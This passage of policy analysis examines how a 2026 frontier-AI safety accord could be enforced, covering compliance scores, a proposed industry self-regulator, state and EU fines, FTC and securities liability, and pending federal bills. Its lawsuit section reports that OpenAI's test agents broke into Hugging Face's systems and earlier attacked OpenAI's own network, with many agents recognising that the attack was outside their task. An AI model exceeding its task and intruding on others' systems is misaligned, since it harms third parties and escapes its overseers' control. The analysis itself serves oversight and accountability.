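The study covers five of the accord's six signatories. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%, for an average of 71%. xAI did not sign the 2023 commitments and has no score. These scores are a poor basis for predicting how well the signatories will keep the new accord, because its four broad commitments have little in common with the study's 30 indicators, several of which concern children, privacy or climate change.

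The scores show that companies usually took steps that were visible, inexpensive and clearly defined, such as joining a body, but left much less evidence that the body did anything. It is therefore reasonable to expect all six signatories to name an auditor and form an internal team by about the end of the year, especially since officials and reporters will be watching. There is much less reason to expect that outsiders will learn what the auditors found or whether the companies acted on it.

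The accord is more precise than the 2023 pledges, at least since the companies added dates, and an auditor is a kind of monitoring mechanism. But it doesn't correct the flaw the study identified, because the results go to the directors and the public can't check them. A transparency report on the study's six-month schedule would be due at the end of March 2027, and the companies have not promised one. The accord also sets the same four layers for Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, as for companies whose main product is a frontier model.

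Research on the chemical industry gives a further reason for caution. After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which for years had no outside audits and no real sanctions. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Companies with poor records may have joined to improve their reputations. The AI accord has audits from the beginning, which is an important difference, but it has no sanctions either.

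### A self-regulator without a statute

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator. It could supply some of what the accord lacks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a similar body in a July 2026 essay, but he wanted federal oversight, which the companies' plan leaves out.

The authority was still a plan when the companies signed the accord. The Super Intelligence Force may give the idea official support. Under the White House's plan for the force, Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

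FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates, but most of its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress amended in 1938 to allow self-regulators of this kind. The table shows what an AI authority would lack without a similar statute.

| What FINRA can rely on | Where it comes from | An AI authority without a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join | Statute | A developer could refuse to join, or leave |
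| An expelled firm can't do business with the public | Statute | An expelled developer could keep selling its models |
| Firms must hand over records and answer questions | FINRA rules, which the statute makes binding on members | Only what members agree to by contract |
| Fines for breaking the rules | Statute, which requires FINRA to discipline members | Contractual penalties, which a company could avoid by leaving before it broke a rule |
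| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most rules and hears appeals | Statute | No public body to correct rules that are too lenient or that favour the founders |
| Broad protection from lawsuits over its regulatory decisions | Court decisions that rest on its statutory role | Ordinary exposure to lawsuits, including antitrust suits |

Compulsory membership matters most, because the other powers depend on it. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA can't sue a former member to collect an unpaid fine. Brokers usually pay anyway, because a firm that refuses can lose its membership and with it the right to do business. A developer that left an AI authority would lose its good standing and perhaps some customers, but its models would still work.

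SEC oversight protects firms as well as the public. In November 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found that the firm was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body can't have the final say over whether a company stays in business. An AI authority with the power to stop a release would face much the same objection unless a public agency could overrule it.

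Antitrust law is a further obstacle. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut off their direct telephone connections to a dealer without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The exchange lost even though it operated under a federal statute. Three leading AI developers that punished a smaller rival without any such statute would be in a weaker position. Clayton's permission wouldn't change this, because his task force can't grant powers or exemptions it doesn't have.

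The authority could still be useful by writing a common definition of an incident, running the same tests on every member's models, and publishing the names of companies that refused. It could also require each member to deposit a large sum, which the member would lose if it broke a rule or left during an investigation. The deposits would need only a carefully written contract, though the companies would have to agree to risk their own money.

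The American nuclear industry shows how such a body can gain influence. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and rates them privately. It can't close a plant, but the industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong, and a federal regulator that can close plants backs it. Insurers or large customers could similarly refuse to deal with AI developers that didn't join the authority. No insurer has comparable influence over frontier developers today, and no federal agency has clear statutory power to shut down a dangerous model.

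### Fines and who can seek them

State laws penalize violations of some reporting rules. Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The penalty applies when the developer fails to report a critical safety incident, fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids, or breaks its own safety framework. Only the California Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty.

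Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but they would not face this fine for staying silent.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation; $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

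New York's legislature first passed much larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the current amounts. In Illinois, the Attorney General will receive incident reports directly, and the annual audits should also produce written evidence of broken pledges.

Neither the California nor the New York law lets victims or members of the public sue over a missing report. If the state's Attorney General lacks the staff, evidence or political will to bring a case, nobody else can bring it under those laws.

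A fine of $1 million is tiny for the largest developers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so it takes in $1 million about every 80 seconds. The maximum European fine for a company of that size would be $12 billion.

The size of the fine matters because a company that reports an incident also faces embarrassment, lost business and lawsuits. A developer might expect these to cost it $20 million. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it pays that amount plus a $1 million fine, so silence is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 95%. With a possible fine of $300 million, the European maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover, silence stops being cheaper once that chance passes about 6%. The $20 million is a guess, and a cover-up usually harms a company more than an early confession, but no plausible estimate would make the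 state fine a strong deterrent by itself.

The European Commission also has more options. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could hurt a developer more than a fine. It can also fine a company for incomplete or misleading answers. But to impose a fine, it must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. These powers took effect only in August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the European market in August 2025 comply with the Act.

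### When a voluntary promise becomes binding

SB 53 makes one kind of pledge enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for not following its own safety framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law in this way. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and the group said the company had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

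The dispute shows how a vague promise can protect the company that made it. An Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the framework clearly required the safeguards, while the company argued that its own wording meant something else. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can break a commitment to pause within 30 minutes of an alert but will almost never break one to respond "as appropriate". State officials could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for what frameworks contain, but SB 53 leaves most of the substance to the developer.

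Consumer protection law is another way to enforce pledges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook settled a case of this kind in 2012 by accepting an FTC order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. If a signatory of the accord told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC could plausibly bring a similar case, even though the accord is voluntary.

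A vague or merely unfulfilled aim would be much harder to prosecute, since the FTC must show that a statement was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. The administration may not want to try. Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but left out the FTC. But one of the Super Intelligence Force's vice-chairs, Andrew Ferguson, knows this power well, as Trump made him the FTC's chairman in 2025.

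Companies that sell shares to the public have a further reason to be truthful. Investors can sue if a prospectus leaves out or misstates something important, usually without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. According to Duball, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says that autonomous models could increase the potential for harm. A general warning gives some protection, but not if the company describes a risk as hypothetical when it knows the harm has already happened. For a company worth a trillion dollars or more, a lawsuit over a fall in its share price could cost far more than any state fine.

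This pressure does not apply equally to every developer. According to Basu, OpenAI has postponed its own share sale until it can "make confident safety decisions". Securities law also protects investors' money, so a developer may not have to disclose a dangerous near miss that would not affect its share price.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for reporting, so SB 53's fine for failing to report doesn't apply. But OpenAI faces a class action over the attack. Duball reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in California state court in San Francisco under the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, the state's law against hacking.

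That law is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets owners of computers or data sue for losses from unauthorised access. The plaintiffs will have to show that they suffered such a loss, which may be difficult for people whose data the agents could have reached but did not take.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", a word that appears throughout the statute's list of offences. The agents plainly entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, and METR found that many recognised the attack was outside their task. But the law applies to people and companies, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know of the attack until a week after it ended. The plaintiffs might argue that OpenAI knew enough because staff had seen agents reach the internet in May and attack OpenAI's own network in June. OpenAI could answer that knowing about a risk is different from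 knowingly breaking into a particular company.

According to Duball, the plaintiffs cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. Another California law, AB 316, addresses this defense more directly. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm on its own. The plaintiffs would still have to prove the rest of their case, and OpenAI could still dispute whether it caused the harm or could have foreseen it.

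A negligence claim might fit the facts better because it would depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, not on what the company knew about the attack itself. The ignored warnings would be central evidence. But plaintiffs in negligence cases often struggle to recover purely financial losses, and Hugging Face, which probably has the clearest losses, has publicly asked for computing resources and disclosure instead of damages.

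Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could reveal a lot, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath if the case gets past its early stages. They could ask who decided on 27 June to let the test continue, and what executives did about the earlier warnings from staff, which were outside the scope of METR's investigation. But courts can keep such material confidential, and many companies settle before it becomes public. A company that expects a lawsuit may also tell its staff to write less down, which would leave future investigators with poorer records.

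The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will also give European victims a new way to claim compensation. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective AI product will not have to prove negligence, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. But only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the directive.

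### Bills that would let officials stop a model

Three bills before Congress would go beyond fines. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
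|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model would need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

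A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, so the power to block a release is harder for it to ignore. But that power would also give developers another reason not to look for worrying test results. The SAFE AI Act would partly address this by having government evaluators test models before both internal and public deployment, without waiting for companies to volunteer their results.

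The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues don't describe the legal test in detail, but if liability depended only on the action and the harm, Hugging Face could claim its losses without proving that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack. OpenAI would then have had a financial reason to investigate in May. Because a near miss causes no loss, this liability would not force a company to disclose one, so it could only supplement a reporting duty.

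None of these powers is close to taking effect. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months after it became law. It is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, and Trump opposes new federal rules. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
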